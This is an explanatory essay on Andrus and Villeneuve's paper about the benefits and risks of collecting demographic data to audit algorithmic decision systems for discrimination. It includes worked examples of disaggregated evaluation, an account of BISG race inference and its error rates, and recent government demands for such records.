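# Andrus and Villeneuve on the risks of collecting demographic data for algorithmic fairness

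## The paper's question and the case for collecting demographic data

Algorithmic fairness is a field of research, mostly within computer science, on how software treats different groups of people. Researchers mainly study decision systems, meaning software that makes or informs decisions about people, such as whom to interview for a job, whom to lend to, or which patients need extra care. To find out whether a system disadvantages a group, such as women or Black applicants, they compare its results for that group with its results for others. This comparison requires demographic data, which are records that sort people by race, gender, sexuality, age, disability and similar categories. Many organisations that run decision systems hold little demographic data beyond gender and age.

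In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), McKane Andrus and Sarah Villeneuve asked under what conditions organisations should collect demographic data and use it to check for discrimination. Both worked at the Partnership on AI, which paid for the study and is a non-profit funded by philanthropic and corporate contributions. They presented the paper in Seoul in June 2022 at FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. The paper reports no new experiment and draws instead on published research and a year of calls, a workshop and a conference session with outside experts, so its conclusions depend on its reasoning and the strength of its cases.

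### Where the question came from

The paper grew out of an earlier interview study. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 practitioners from 26 organisations about their attempts to get demographic data for bias checks. They presented the results at FAccT in March 2021. Almost every interviewee called access to the data a significant barrier. Nearly all the companies that gathered their own data had gender and age. But outside hiring, healthcare and the occasional financial service, few teams had data on race, so most did not test for racial bias. One product manager in social media said people would ask "Where's race?" whenever the team ran an assessment.

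Privacy rules partly explain why companies often did not collect demographic data. EU law gives race, but not gender or age, its strictest protection, and corporate legal teams followed the same logic even though about 80% of the interviewees worked in the United States. Lawyers also worried that a company that measured a disparity without a plan to fix it would create evidence against itself. Companies that the public already distrusted over data did not want to start asking users their race. When companies did ask, few people answered, and those who did had to pick from categories that one manager of hiring software traced back to the 1960s. The rules for American lending are inconsistent. Lenders must collect demographic data from mortgage applicants and may collect almost none for other credit products, yet regulators hold them to anti-discrimination standards for both.

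The researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks, and 34 of the 38 interviewees worked at for-profit technology companies. The interviews therefore identify the obstacles well but are weak evidence of how common each one is. Andrus and colleagues thought several of the obstacles raised a real question about whether companies should have the data at all, so they did not conclude that the obstacles should simply be lowered.

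Andrus and Villeneuve addressed that question when they led the writing of the Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision Making and Its Consequences* (2021), a white paper that lists three risks of not using demographic data and six risks of using it. In their 2022 conference paper, they kept the six risks of using the data, moved the case for collection into the background sections, and added possible remedies. The white paper is the better source for the arguments in favour of collection.

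### What group labels make visible

The basic tool is disaggregated evaluation, which means measuring a system's results separately for each demographic group and comparing them. Suppose a company uses a system to choose which of 1,000 applicants to interview.

| | Applicants | Invited | Invitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 600 | 180 | 30% |
| Group B | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 260 | 26% |

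Without group labels, the company sees only the bottom row, where the 26% rate doesn't look wrong. With labels, it can divide group B's 20% by group A's 30% and get 0.67. Under a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against workplace discrimination, a ratio below four-fifths may indicate a problem. Practitioners in hiring told Andrus and colleagues that they test their models against this "80% rule". Group B would need 96 invitations to reach the threshold and 120 to match group A's rate.

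The gap does not prove discrimination. Group B's applicants may have less of some experience that the job requires, or the system may be marking them down for something irrelevant. But nobody can investigate which without first seeing the gap. Deleting the group column from the company's records would not close the gap, since the same 80 people from group B would still get invitations.

### Three ways to obtain the labels

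Organisations get group labels in three ways. In self-identification, people state their own category, usually by choosing from a list. In ascription, another person assigns the category, for example from a photograph. In inference, a statistical model estimates the category from other data. The standard American method for inferring race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability of each race from a person's surname and place of residence. *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024), a guide from the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, gives the example of a surname and zip code that yield probabilities of 73% white, 22% Black, 4% Asian or Pacific Islander and 1% Hispanic. Some analysts use these probabilities directly. Others, including Meta, assign the person to the most likely category if its probability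 passes a threshold, which Meta set at 50%.

Andrus and Villeneuve compare the three on privacy, data quality and cost:

| | Self-identification | Ascription | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Least risk, because people take part and know what they disclosed | People have no say and may not know | People have no say and may not know |
| Accuracy | Probably the highest | Much lower | Lower, and the riskiest when used alone |
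| Completeness | Often sparse, because many people decline | More complete | More complete; can also fill gaps in other data |
| Cost | High: the company must explain itself and take on legal risk | High for large datasets, because paid staff do the labelling | Low |

Self-identified data is sparse, and the people who decline to provide it are not a random sample. Bogen notes that some communities withhold or misreport their details more often than others, which can skew comparisons between groups. Ascription is even less accurate. Bogen cites healthcare research in which observers' labels had error rates of up to 66% when compared with patients' own answers, and no observer can tell a person's sexuality from a photograph of their face. Still, ascription is better suited than self-identification to studying discrimination based on appearance. If hosts on a rental platform turn guests away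 because of how they look, the relevant fact is the race that hosts perceive, so Airbnb had an outside partner record perceived race for a subset of its users.

Andrus and Villeneuve call inference extremely common in practice. It is cheap, and in many sectors the law bars companies from asking people their race but not from estimating it to check for discrimination. The earlier interviews only partly support this. Finance teams relied on BISG, following their regulator's example, but practitioners elsewhere rarely used inferred race, and one in hiring was baffled that anyone would. It would be safer to say that inference is common in credit and healthcare.

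### The harms of not collecting

A machine-learning system can produce unequal results even without a field for race or gender, because it learns correlations from past records, which can reflect past inequality. According to the Partnership on AI white paper, a model can in effect reconstruct a person's demographic category by combining zip code, income and parental status if doing so improves its predictions. Even when wealth and education don't stand in for race, they differ between groups because of past discrimination, and a system that rewards them perpetuates that difference. Designers can also build inequality into the system's goal. A British algorithm for university admissions, for example, defined aptitude partly by the quality of an applicant's school, which put applicants from poorer schools at a disadvantage.

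For these reasons a company cannot make a system fair just by withholding demographic data from it. Researchers call that policy "fairness through unawareness" or, in the case of race, "colour-blindness", and many legal frameworks accept it as non-discriminatory. According to Andrus and Villeneuve, the results have often been just as discriminatory as whatever the software replaced. In an interview from the earlier study, a healthcare manager described a model that predicted worse outcomes from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, for patients who spoke English as a second language. The team traced part of the problem to a lack of Spanish-language material about the condition, which had to be fixed outside the model. If they had removed the language field to keep the model neutral, they would have lost that clue.

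Testing a system with demographic data is also different from feeding that data into the system. At the financial firms in the interview study, the engineers who built the models never saw customers' race. A compliance team with special access tested each finished model and sent it back if the results were discriminatory.

When nobody measures discrimination, the people it affects have to discover it themselves. Google Photos labelled pictures of Black users as gorillas, and Google removed the label after users publicised it. Apple's credit card reportedly offered women lower limits, and that complaint also spread through social media. Andrus and Villeneuve describe a cycle in which a company releases a system, individuals expose an egregious failure, and the company patches it. A handful of scandals cannot show how much discrimination goes unnoticed, and the Apple case rests on users' reports.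 But there is good reason to think that scandals expose only the most obvious failures. Users can see an offensive label in their own photos, but a rejected applicant from group B in the example above gets the same letter as one from group A, and so cannot tell from it whether the system discriminates.

The remaining harm the white paper describes is invisibility, in which institutions overlook groups missing from their data. Its example is COVID-19. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms, but state and local authorities often left it out. Zhang, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Imputation of Missing Race and Ethnicity*, examined the CDC's individual case records up to September 2020. Race was missing for 35.8% of cases and ethnicity for 47.2%. The share of cases missing race ranged from under 1% in Washington, DC,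 to nearly all in Oklahoma. By March 2021, 42% of cases nationwide still had race and ethnicity missing or unknown, according to *Missing Race and Ethnicity Data among COVID-19 Cases in Massachusetts*.

Analysts commonly drop the incomplete records. Zhang and colleagues instead filled the gaps statistically, compared the two approaches, and found that missing labels had distorted the estimated case rates in both directions. With the gaps filled, the estimate for Pacific Islanders rose from about 3 times the white rate to about 4 times, with wide margins of error. For Black Americans it fell from 2.1 times to between 1.8 and 1.9.

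Andrus and Villeneuve write that the gaps "largely obscured" the vulnerability of Black, Indigenous and Latino people to the virus, which is too strong. Even the incomplete records showed Black Americans catching COVID-19 at about twice the rate of white Americans. The US health department's inspector general notes in *CDC Found Ways To Use Data To Understand and Address COVID-19* that reports pointed to higher risks for people of colour from the beginning. The same review found that the data gave an incomplete picture of the disparities, and that the CDC had to supplement them with emergency department records and census figures. The gaps hid the size and location of the problem more than its existence, but a health agency needs to know the size and location to decide where to put testing sites.

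Bogen restated the case for measurement in a 2024 guide, when governments had come to expect organisations to look for bias in their own systems. Bogen warns that too much deference to privacy can hinder work against discrimination. But Bogen, who discloses having worked on some of Meta's efforts in this area, does not argue that missing data justifies collecting everything. An analyst can compare results between mostly white and mostly Black zip codes without labelling any resident, or send a résumé screener fictional candidates whose names suggest different backgrounds. These methods allow some testing without collecting individuals' demographic data. To learn how a lender or employer treated actual people, however, Bogen writes that an analyst generally needs some information about who those people are.

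Some people object to governments requiring even basic records. Since 1966 the EEOC has made companies with at least 100 employees report each year how many workers of each sex and race they employ in ten broad job categories. In July 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to propose ending the requirement. It argued that enforcement does not need the data and that the burden outweighs the benefit, according to Greene (2026) in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, added that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate to diversify their workforces. Civil rights groups answered that the agency would lose a critical tool for finding patterns of discrimination. The agency's own practice supports them on that point, since it has historically used the reports to set enforcement priorities and inform some investigations, according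 to Olson and Savage (2026) in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*.

### The thesis

Andrus and Villeneuve are cautious for a different reason: collecting demographic data can harm the people it describes. They accept most of the case above, but disagree with its assumption that fairness will follow once an organisation has the data and a clever enough method. They argue that more data is not always the answer, and that collecting it can create or worsen harm for people who are already marginalised. They say they do not oppose all use of demographic data. They want organisations to confront the risks before and during collection, and they name six.

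Individuals face three risks: they may lose privacy, be given a wrong or ill-fitting label, or have their data misused, meaning used for a purpose other than the one for which an organisation collected it or obtained consent. Communities face three others: wider surveillance in the name of fairness, categories that misrepresent a whole group or reinforce its oppression, and private control over what counts as discrimination.

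## The risks of exposure, misuse, surveillance and company control

Four of the six risks concern who gets hold of demographic data and what they do with it.

### Privacy

To compare a system's results by group, someone has to link each person's group to their result. Some methods do this without exposing anyone, but in 2022 Andrus and Villeneuve judged them experimental and little used. So at some stage, most collection efforts create a record that ties an individual to a race, religion or sexuality, and anyone who can see the record can use it against that person.

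One possible result is direct discrimination, which Andrus and Villeneuve describe as relatively common in hiring, advertising and pricing. Many countries ban it, but it is hard to prove in individual cases. Advertisers defend different treatment as more helpful to users, but most Facebook users in a survey the paper cites were uncomfortable with it. There is good evidence that discrimination persists, but it is weak evidence about the role of fairness data. The hiring studies behind the claim are field experiments in which employers learn an applicant's race from a name or a meeting, without any demographic database. A company can also keep the data away from people who might abuse it, as the financial firms in the earlier interview study kept customers' race from their engineers.

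Governments can do more damage with such records than employers can. The paper's example is the detention and deportation of people who lack legal status in the United States. Even without a field for immigration status, officials can use country of birth, spoken language and contact lists to help infer it. State agencies increasingly ask companies for data, so Andrus and Villeneuve want practitioners to consider what violence people might face before asking them to categorise themselves.

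Removing names gives only partial protection. Suppose a company shares staff records without names that list age, office, job, ethnicity and salary. If only one person of Samoan descent works in the Leeds office, a colleague can find that person's row and read their salary. Members of small groups are the easiest to re-identify, because few other people share their combination of details.

People can lose privacy even if they disclose nothing. Andrus and Villeneuve use Solon Barocas and Karen Levy's term "privacy dependencies" for cases in which one person's privacy depends on what similar people reveal. A platform can learn which habits tend to go with race from users who state theirs, then use that pattern to infer the race of users who never answered. Facebook inferred its users' "ethnic affinity" and faced a public backlash. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) bought mobile phone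 location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants. Andrus and Villeneuve see that case as an example of how knowing the status of some people can help an agency watch a much larger group.

This privacy argument is the hardest to answer with better consent forms, because people who refuse have no say over what others' answers reveal about them. How serious the problem is depends on what the organisation does with the labels. A company that trains a model to predict race creates the full problem, while one that compares invitation rates once and deletes the file adds very little to what advertisers can already infer.

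### Misuse

Andrus and Villeneuve define data misuse as use beyond the original purpose or consent, whether or not that use is legal. This includes passing data to third parties. They cite Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that claims to have collected over three billion images from social media.

Their main example comes from American federal prisons. In 2019 the US government developed PATTERN, a tool trained on criminal histories and demographic data to estimate a prisoner's risk of reoffending and guide decisions about rehabilitation programmes. On 26 March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, Attorney General William Barr made the PATTERN score a key factor in deciding which prisoners to move to home confinement. Anyone who scored above "minimum" lost priority. Partnership on AI's *Why PATTERN Should Not Be Used*, published that April, counted 1,576 transfers since the memo, just over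 1% of the more than 140,000 people at risk of infection. The tool estimated the chance of re-arrest, largely for low-level crimes, and did not factor in diabetes or lung disease. Nobody had tested it on people leaving prison early during a pandemic. An earlier version had given the minimum score to 7% of Black men and 30% of white men, according to Partnership on AI's *Taking a Stand Against AI Misuse*.

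Barr's use of the scores was unsound, but it is a weak example of data misuse. The Heritage Foundation's *The First Step Act's Risk and Needs Assessment Program* says PATTERN was also meant to help officials decide who could serve the rest of a sentence in home confinement. If so, Barr extended an existing purpose to cover earlier transfers in unusual conditions. The data stayed within the prison system, and prisoners had little say over the original use either. PATTERN is better evidence for Andrus and Villeneuve's narrower point that organisations can seldom foresee every use of data when they collect it.

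This is one reason Andrus and Villeneuve distrust ordinary consent. EU law requires companies to tell people why they are collecting personal data, who will receive it and how long they will keep it. Companies often meet the requirement with a banner that offers "accept all" or "decline". People accept because they need the service and see no reasonable alternative. A longer explanation doesn't help, because people skip it.

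Andrus and Villeneuve propose that a company agree with people on the goals of the data use and on who will have access. The company would tell them about new uses as they emerged. It would later report how it had used the data to find or reduce discrimination, and ask whether they still wanted to take part. For example, a hiring platform might write to applicants a year later to say that it had found a gap in interview rates and changed its screening. This would be much closer to real consent than a consent banner is. But each check-in also gives people another chance to leave, and self-identified data is already sparse. An agreement between a company and its users also doesn't bind a government that demands the records.

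### Two recent government demands

The US government has since tested that weakness twice. Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. Under a 2013 policy, ICE did not use Medicaid records for immigration enforcement. In July 2025, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid signed an agreement that gave immigration officers access to the personal data of millions of enrollees, according to KFF's *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement*. ICE rescinded the 2013 policy that October, according to NPR's *Medicaid can share data with ICE*.

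California and other states sued. Judge Vince Chhabria blocked the sharing in August 2025 because the agencies had not properly explained their change of policy. After the agencies published their reasons, he let some of the sharing go ahead in December, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), which covers records from 22 states. Health officials may give ICE the immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number of people living in the country unlawfully, because Congress has clearly authorised it. They may not share health records, or anything about citizens and permanent residents.

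Officials soon broke those limits. On 7 January 2026 they sent ICE a file on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally. ICE then shared the data with Palantir, a data analytics company whose app shows agents the addresses of people they may deport, according to NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026). Chhabria paused the sharing in late May. Health officials later resent the file by mistake, and ICE found that half a dozen users still had copies of the original. ICE told the court that it had deleted the second file without using it for enforcement, and Palantir said the dataset was no longer on its systems either.

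The judge's distinction is hard to apply to Medicaid records. Emergency Medicaid pays hospitals for urgent care whatever the patient's immigration status, and its data systems do not separate undocumented patients from many immigrants who are in the country lawfully, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists (2026). On 3 September 2026 Chhabria ruled that ICE may not have the data of people with valid visas, Becker's reports in *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He told the two sides to agree on how to protect others with temporary permission to stay, so the exact limits remained unsettled. That month a New York judge refused to block a broader plan to share aid recipients' information across agencies, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*.

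The Medicaid case fits the definition of data misuse far better than PATTERN does. People gave their addresses to get health cover, and a later government used those addresses to find people to deport. A court approved part of this use. But the states had collected the data to run an insurance programme rather than to audit fairness, and a national list of current addresses is much more useful to ICE than a small audit sample would be. The case shows that a government can abandon a promise about data and that copies are hard to recall, but it doesn't show how often fairness data would be misused in this way.

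The second case is closer to fairness work. In 2025 the EEOC, the workplace discrimination agency, issued a subpoena in its investigation of antisemitism at the University of Pennsylvania. It sought complaints by Jewish employees, the names of staff in the Jewish Studies programme and membership lists for Jewish campus groups. It also sought the names of people who had attended listening sessions held by the university's antisemitism task force, according to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Federal Court Enforces EEOC Subpoena to UPenn in Antisemitism Probe*. The commission said it needed to contact employees who might have experienced antisemitism. Penn handed over nearly 900 pages and offered to tell employees about the investigation, but it withheld the personal details.

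Penn argued that disclosure would discourage people from joining Jewish groups, WHYY reported. The AAUP, a national association of university faculty, objected that lists of Jewish people recalled twentieth-century antisemitism. According to The Daily Pennsylvanian (2026), Judge Gerald Pappert criticised such comparisons and on 31 March 2026 ordered Penn to comply, but did not require it to reveal which Jewish organisation anyone belonged to. He later paused the order while Penn appealed.

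On 23 July the EEOC dropped the subpoena and Penn dropped its appeal. Penn said that none of the contact information had been disclosed (Wiessner, 2026, *US agency drops bid to force Penn to provide names*). The wider investigation could continue, but the EEOC agreed not to seek the information by other means (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In October the AAUP won an appeal that vacated Pappert's order (Unglesbee, 2026, *AAUP gets order over Jewish employee records at Penn 'off the books'*), so the order is no longer a precedent.

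Only some of the records the EEOC wanted came from efforts against discrimination. Membership lists and staff directories exist for other reasons, but the names from the listening sessions belonged to people who had gone to help the university deal with antisemitism. The EEOC's stated aim was also to fight antisemitism, so it is debatable whether giving it those names would have been misuse. But the people at the sessions had agreed to talk to their employer, and many might not have gone if they had expected a federal agency to get their names and phone numbers. The episode shows that an organisation's records of its own fairness work can attract a government demand, though it is best read as a near miss because no one's details got out.

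### Surveillance

Surveillance is a risk to whole communities. Companies and governments already want to know how their products and services affect particular groups, and calls to collect demographic data for fairness give them a respectable reason to watch those groups more closely. Andrus and Villeneuve cite research finding that institutions routinely make the most disadvantaged communities "hypervisible" through invasive and experimental data collection. Institutions usually justify this by saying the data will improve services or direct resources to the people who need them, which is also how fairness audits are justified.

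People who know they are being watched may change what they say and do, which researchers call a chilling effect. Some may avoid behaviour that would lead a platform to label them, or worry about confirming a stereotype. The paper takes an example from the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove about Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay and bisexual men. Grindr let users state their HIV status in their profiles, but the number who did so fell sharply after they learned that it had shared this information with analytics firms.

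Grindr's users were reacting to a breach of their expectations about health data, and Andrus and Villeneuve don't say how large the fall was. The example is good evidence that people withdraw when a company passes on sensitive information, but weaker evidence that they would withdraw if a company asked for their race, explained why and kept the answers to itself. The Medicaid evidence is similarly limited. The Economic Policy Institute warns that fear of enforcement may keep immigrant families and their citizen relatives away from health care, which is a plausible prediction rather than a measured effect.

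Even a modest chilling effect would matter for an audit, because it could leave the least data on the groups the audit is meant to protect. Andrus and Villeneuve recommend starting from what a community wants to find out. They add that small studies and interviews can also reveal unequal treatment. These methods expose fewer people, but they are less suited to detecting a modest gap across thousands of decisions.

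### Company control

A company that audits its own system decides which outcome to count and which definition of fairness to apply. Andrus and Villeneuve expect fear of legal liability to shape these choices, since that fear motivates much of the work on fairness. The law often assumes that neutral treatment, meaning the same rule for everyone, leads to equality, so most methods in use try to make decisions more neutral. But a neutral rule tends to preserve inequality between groups that start from unequal positions.

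Companies also favour definitions of fairness that they can write as a formula, because they can apply the same formula to race, sex and disability, and at any scale. A common choice is equality of true positive rates. It requires that, among people who merit a positive decision, the same share of each group receives one. Suppose the company in the earlier example, which invited 180 of 600 applicants from group A and 80 of 400 from group B, considers 200 applicants from group A and 80 from group B to be qualified.

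| | Applicants | Qualified, by the company's standard | Qualified and invited | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 600 | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| Group B | 400 | 80 | 60 | 75% |

The system fully satisfies this definition of fairness but fails the four-fifths rule, because group B's overall invitation rate is 0.67 of group A's. Both calculations are correct, and the company can publish the one it prefers. The company also decided who counted as qualified. If it required ten years of unbroken employment, for instance, it would exclude many people who had taken time off to raise children.

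Andrus and Villeneuve report that Ben Green and Salomé Viljoen object to formal definitions of fairness on these grounds. A formula treats the moment of decision as the only place to intervene and takes everything earlier as given, including the reasons fewer of group B's applicants qualify. A company can satisfy the formula by adjusting its predictions without looking into those reasons.

An organisation's findings also depend on what other data it holds. An auditor may find that a tool for predicting reoffending gives worse scores to one group, but cannot tell why without records of how police and judges treated the people involved. Readers may then blame the group for a difference that policing caused.

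The paper uses insurance as its example of an industry that set its own standard. Under "actuarial fairness", each person should pay for their own risk, which insurers estimate partly from the record of the person's demographic group. If members of one group claim an average of $500 a year and members of another claim $700, an actuarially fair insurer charges the second group more, even if a particular member has never made a claim. Andrus and Villeneuve say that the industry used such statistics to justify what people might previously have called outright discrimination. The law also permits such pricing in many cases. The example shows that detailed group data can help defend unequal treatment as well as expose it.

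Of the four risks, company control is the one an audit creates most directly, because someone always has to choose how to measure fairness. Withholding demographic data from the company would not remove this risk. A company without group labels has even more freedom to call its system fair, since no one can produce figures to contradict it. The risk is a stronger reason to give outsiders a say in choosing the measure than to leave the data uncollected.

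### The objection that audits distract

Some critics argue that a better audit would not solve the problem. Andrus and Villeneuve cite Agathe Balayn and Seda Gürses, who argue that work on removing bias draws attention away from other, possibly greater harms. They also cite Chelsea Barabas for the more radical view that the main harm of some systems comes from using them at all. Suppose police use facial recognition to identify people at protests, and the software makes more mistakes with Black faces. An audit might lead the vendor to even out the error rates, and the police could then identify Black protesters more reliably. Someone who thinks the police should not be tracking protesters would consider this worse. Andrus and Villeneuve write that in such cases collecting demographic data will likely do more harm than good.

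The best reply is that discrimination continues whether or not anyone measures it. Refusing to audit a system does not stop its use, and it leaves the people the system treats unfairly without the evidence they would need to object. Evidence of bias has also helped to end the use of a system. Andrus and Villeneuve themselves mention that Amazon scrapped a résumé-screening tool after it turned out to penalise experience with groups such as "Women Who Code". The Partnership on AI drew on racial comparisons when it argued that prisons should not use PATTERN to decide who went home.

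Both sides can cite PATTERN's later history. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, reported that tests by race showed some versions of the tool overestimated the risk that Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners would reoffend. Its consultants set out to reduce the differences, and in August 2024 the agency published a fourth review, the *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*. A critic such as Barabas could fairly complain that officials keep refining the tool when they should be asking whether prisons need it. But a prisoner with an inflated score is worse off if nobody checks it, and the reviews do not prevent anyone from arguing for abolition. An organisation should decide whether to use a system before it plans an audit, and the argument that audits are a distraction is strongest where it has skipped that step.

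## The risks of wrong labels and ill-fitting categories

The other two risks arise even if nobody leaks, sells or seizes the data. An individual may get the wrong label, or the available labels may fit a whole group poorly.

### When the label is wrong for a person

Andrus and Villeneuve distinguish two ways demographic data can misdescribe a person. In miscategorization, a suitable category exists but the person is assigned to a different one, as when a statistical model labels a Black applicant white. In misrepresentation, no available category suits the person, as when a form offers a non-binary applicant only "male" and "female". Reducing misrepresentation requires changing the categories, because more accurate labelling reduces only miscategorization.

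It can be hard to say whether a label is wrong at all, because "race" refers to several things. The paper draws on the sociologist Wendy Roth, who separates race into dimensions:

| Dimension | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Self-identity | The race a person considers themselves to be |
| Self-classification | The category the person picks on an official form |
| Observed race | The race others take the person to be, from appearance or from cues such as accent and surname |
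| Reflected race | The race the person believes others take them to be |
| Phenotype | Physical appearance, such as skin colour |

A man with a Black mother and a white father might think of himself as mixed, tick "Black" on a form that allows one answer, and look Latino to most landlords. If those landlords turn away Latino tenants, an audit based on the form will count his rejection under the wrong group. Andrus and Villeneuve therefore want organisations to work out how discrimination is likely to happen before they decide what to record. They add that a record of just one dimension will very probably misrepresent people unless it serves a single purpose. An audit of one decision often has a single purpose, so this objection applies more strongly to general demographic databases than to audits.

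Wrong labels may also hurt people directly by making them feel invalidated or rejected. The paper uses the philosopher Ian Hacking's term "looping effect" for what happens when people learn what puts them in a category, start to interpret their own behaviour through it, and change how they act. For example, someone who learns which habits lead a video platform to treat them as queer may drop those habits or adopt more of them.

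This can only happen if people find out about the label. An applicant whose race a company infers for one audit will normally never see the result. Andrus and Villeneuve accept that the looping effect is probably not the main concern when an organisation just wants to compare outcomes. They worry more about platforms such as YouTube and TikTok, which tailor recommendations to what users tell them. The statistical studies described below don't test the claim about psychological harm, because they compare labels with people's own answers and don't measure how people felt about being mislabelled.

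### When the categories are wrong for a group

A list with too few categories can leave out a whole community. Andrus and Villeneuve use the trans scholar Dean Spade's term "administrative violence" for the loss of services and official recognition that may follow. They cite software that predicts gender from faces and often fails for transgender and non-binary people. Critics and users consider these failures inevitable because the software treats gender as something visible.

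Broad categories can also hide a disadvantaged subgroup. US researchers in health and education have tried to separate Pacific Islanders from Asian Americans for this reason. An analyst who had combined the two groups in the COVID-19 records could have largely missed that Pacific Islanders had a much higher case rate, because Asian Americans are far more numerous.

Longer lists make each group smaller, though, so a few people can change a group's rate noticeably. Suppose a company splits the 400 applicants of group B from the earlier hiring example into eight groups of 50. An invitation rate of 20% in one of these groups means ten people, and three more invitations would raise it to 26%, the average for all applicants. It still makes sense to ask detailed questions, since an analyst can merge narrow categories later but cannot split a broad one.

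Identities can also change over time. Andrus and Villeneuve cite scholars who describe queer and trans identities as fluid, and note that multiracial people may present themselves differently depending on the setting. They want people to at least be able to update their answers when an organisation keeps the data for a long time or uses it in several contexts. They also mention a proposal by Tomasev and colleagues to stop trying to label queer people more accurately and study their experiences of a service instead. Such research can show how a service fails people, but not whether it rejects them more often than others.

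Even a well-chosen category can mislead if readers treat it as a natural cause. Medical researchers have repeatedly attributed differences with social origins to race. Andrus and Villeneuve describe this as the risk of studying race instead of racism, in which researchers look at what groups do and neglect how others treat them. In software that predicts reoffending, for example, the factors that best predict an arrest may be those that attract discriminatory policing. This danger lies in how people interpret data, and a company can reduce it by examining its own rules alongside the group figures. In the hiring example, it would check what the system rewards before looking for shortcomings in group B.

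### How BISG estimates race

To estimate someone's race with BISG, an analyst first looks up the share of each race among people with that surname, which the US Census Bureau publishes. For each race, the analyst multiplies that share by the proportion of the race's whole population that lives in the person's area. Dividing each product by the sum of all of them gives probabilities that add up to 100%:

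P(race given surname and place) = P(race given surname) × P(place given race) ÷ the sum of the same product over all races

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black. One of them lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 1 in 100,000 white Americans and 4 in 100,000 Black Americans. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black, so the probability that this person is Black is 1.6 ÷ 2.2, or 73%. If the person moves to a neighbourhood where the two proportions are reversed, the probability falls to 14%. An analyst who assigns everyone to their most likely race would then change this person's label from Black to white.

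The formula assumes that among people of the same race, surname and place are unrelated. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2024) point out in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that this assumption is less likely to hold for broad categories. "Asian" covers people of Indian, Chinese and Filipino descent, among others, and an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than others in the category to live in the eastern United States. An ill-fitting category can therefore make the statistics worse too. Even so, McCartan and colleagues report that BISG's probabilities are generally accurate in practice.

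That general accuracy conceals large differences between groups. Argyle and Barber (2024), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, tested a version of BISG that also used political party on the 2018 voter files of Florida and North Carolina, where voters state their own race. They assigned each voter to the likeliest race and counted the errors:

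| Self-reported race | Mislabelled in Florida | Mislabelled in North Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| White | 6.7% | 6.9% |
| Black | 33.5% | 34.1% |
| Hispanic | 15.1% | 23.7% |
| Asian | 47.5% | 34.0% |
| Other | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| All voters | 15.1% | 15.4% |

The overall error rate looks tolerable because most voters in both states are white. People outside the four main categories barely appear in the results, which strongly supports Andrus and Villeneuve's concern about inference and narrow category lists.

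The method also mislabelled nearly all Black voters in the wealthiest neighbourhoods. Many Black and white Americans share surnames such as Brown and Johnson, so the estimate depends mainly on the neighbourhood and tends to be wrong for anyone whose race differs from that of most neighbours. Argyle and Barber reduced the error rate for Black voters to 23.1% in Florida and 27.1% in North Carolina with a second model that used more information about voters and their neighbourhoods, but they needed voters' self-reported race to train it.

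### What mislabelling does to an audit

In the hiring example, the company invited 30% of group A's applicants and 20% of group B's. Suppose it has to infer applicants' groups, and a fifth of each labelled group belongs to the other. The measured rates are then 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 20%, or 28%, for the group labelled A and 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 30%, or 22%, for the group labelled B. The gap falls from 10 points to 6, and the ratio between the rates rises from 0.67 to 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold. If a quarter of each labelled group were wrong, the ratio would be 0.82 and the company would pass.

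This calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated to the outcome, so members of group B who are labelled A get invitations at the same 20% rate as the rest of group B. Argyle and Barber's results give reason to doubt that, since the Black people whom BISG mislabels tend to live in richer areas. If the system favours certain neighbourhoods, mislabelled applicants might instead do exactly as well as the group whose label they carry. The labelled groups would then need rates of 32% and 14% for the true rates to remain 30% and 20%.

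| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| A fifth mislabelled, errors unrelated to invitations | 28% | 22% | 6 points |
| A fifth mislabelled, errors follow the neighbourhoods the system favours | 32% | 14% | 18 points |

The same share of wrong labels can make a gap look two-fifths smaller or nearly twice as large as it is. A company that doesn't know any of its applicants' real groups can't tell which has happened.

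Researchers have found errors in both directions among North Carolina voters. McCartan and colleagues compared the shares of Black and white voters registered as Democrats. The true gap was 54.6 percentage points, but the most popular BISG estimator gave 24.1. They explain why weighting, a common method that counts each person towards every race in proportion to their estimated probability of belonging to it, tends to understate gaps. For example, 100 loan applicants might share a surname and a neighbourhood, with half of them Black and half white. If the lender approves 20% of the Black applicants and 40% of the white ones, weighting treats each applicant as half Black and half white and gives an approval rate of 30% for both groups.

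Weighting would avoid this problem if the analyst's race estimates accounted for all the information the decision system used, which is hard to do for a system with hundreds of inputs. McCartan and colleagues' own method estimated the party gap at 48.5 points, much closer to the true figure. It relies on the assumption that surname makes no difference to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share other recorded traits. That assumption fails if employers discriminate by name.

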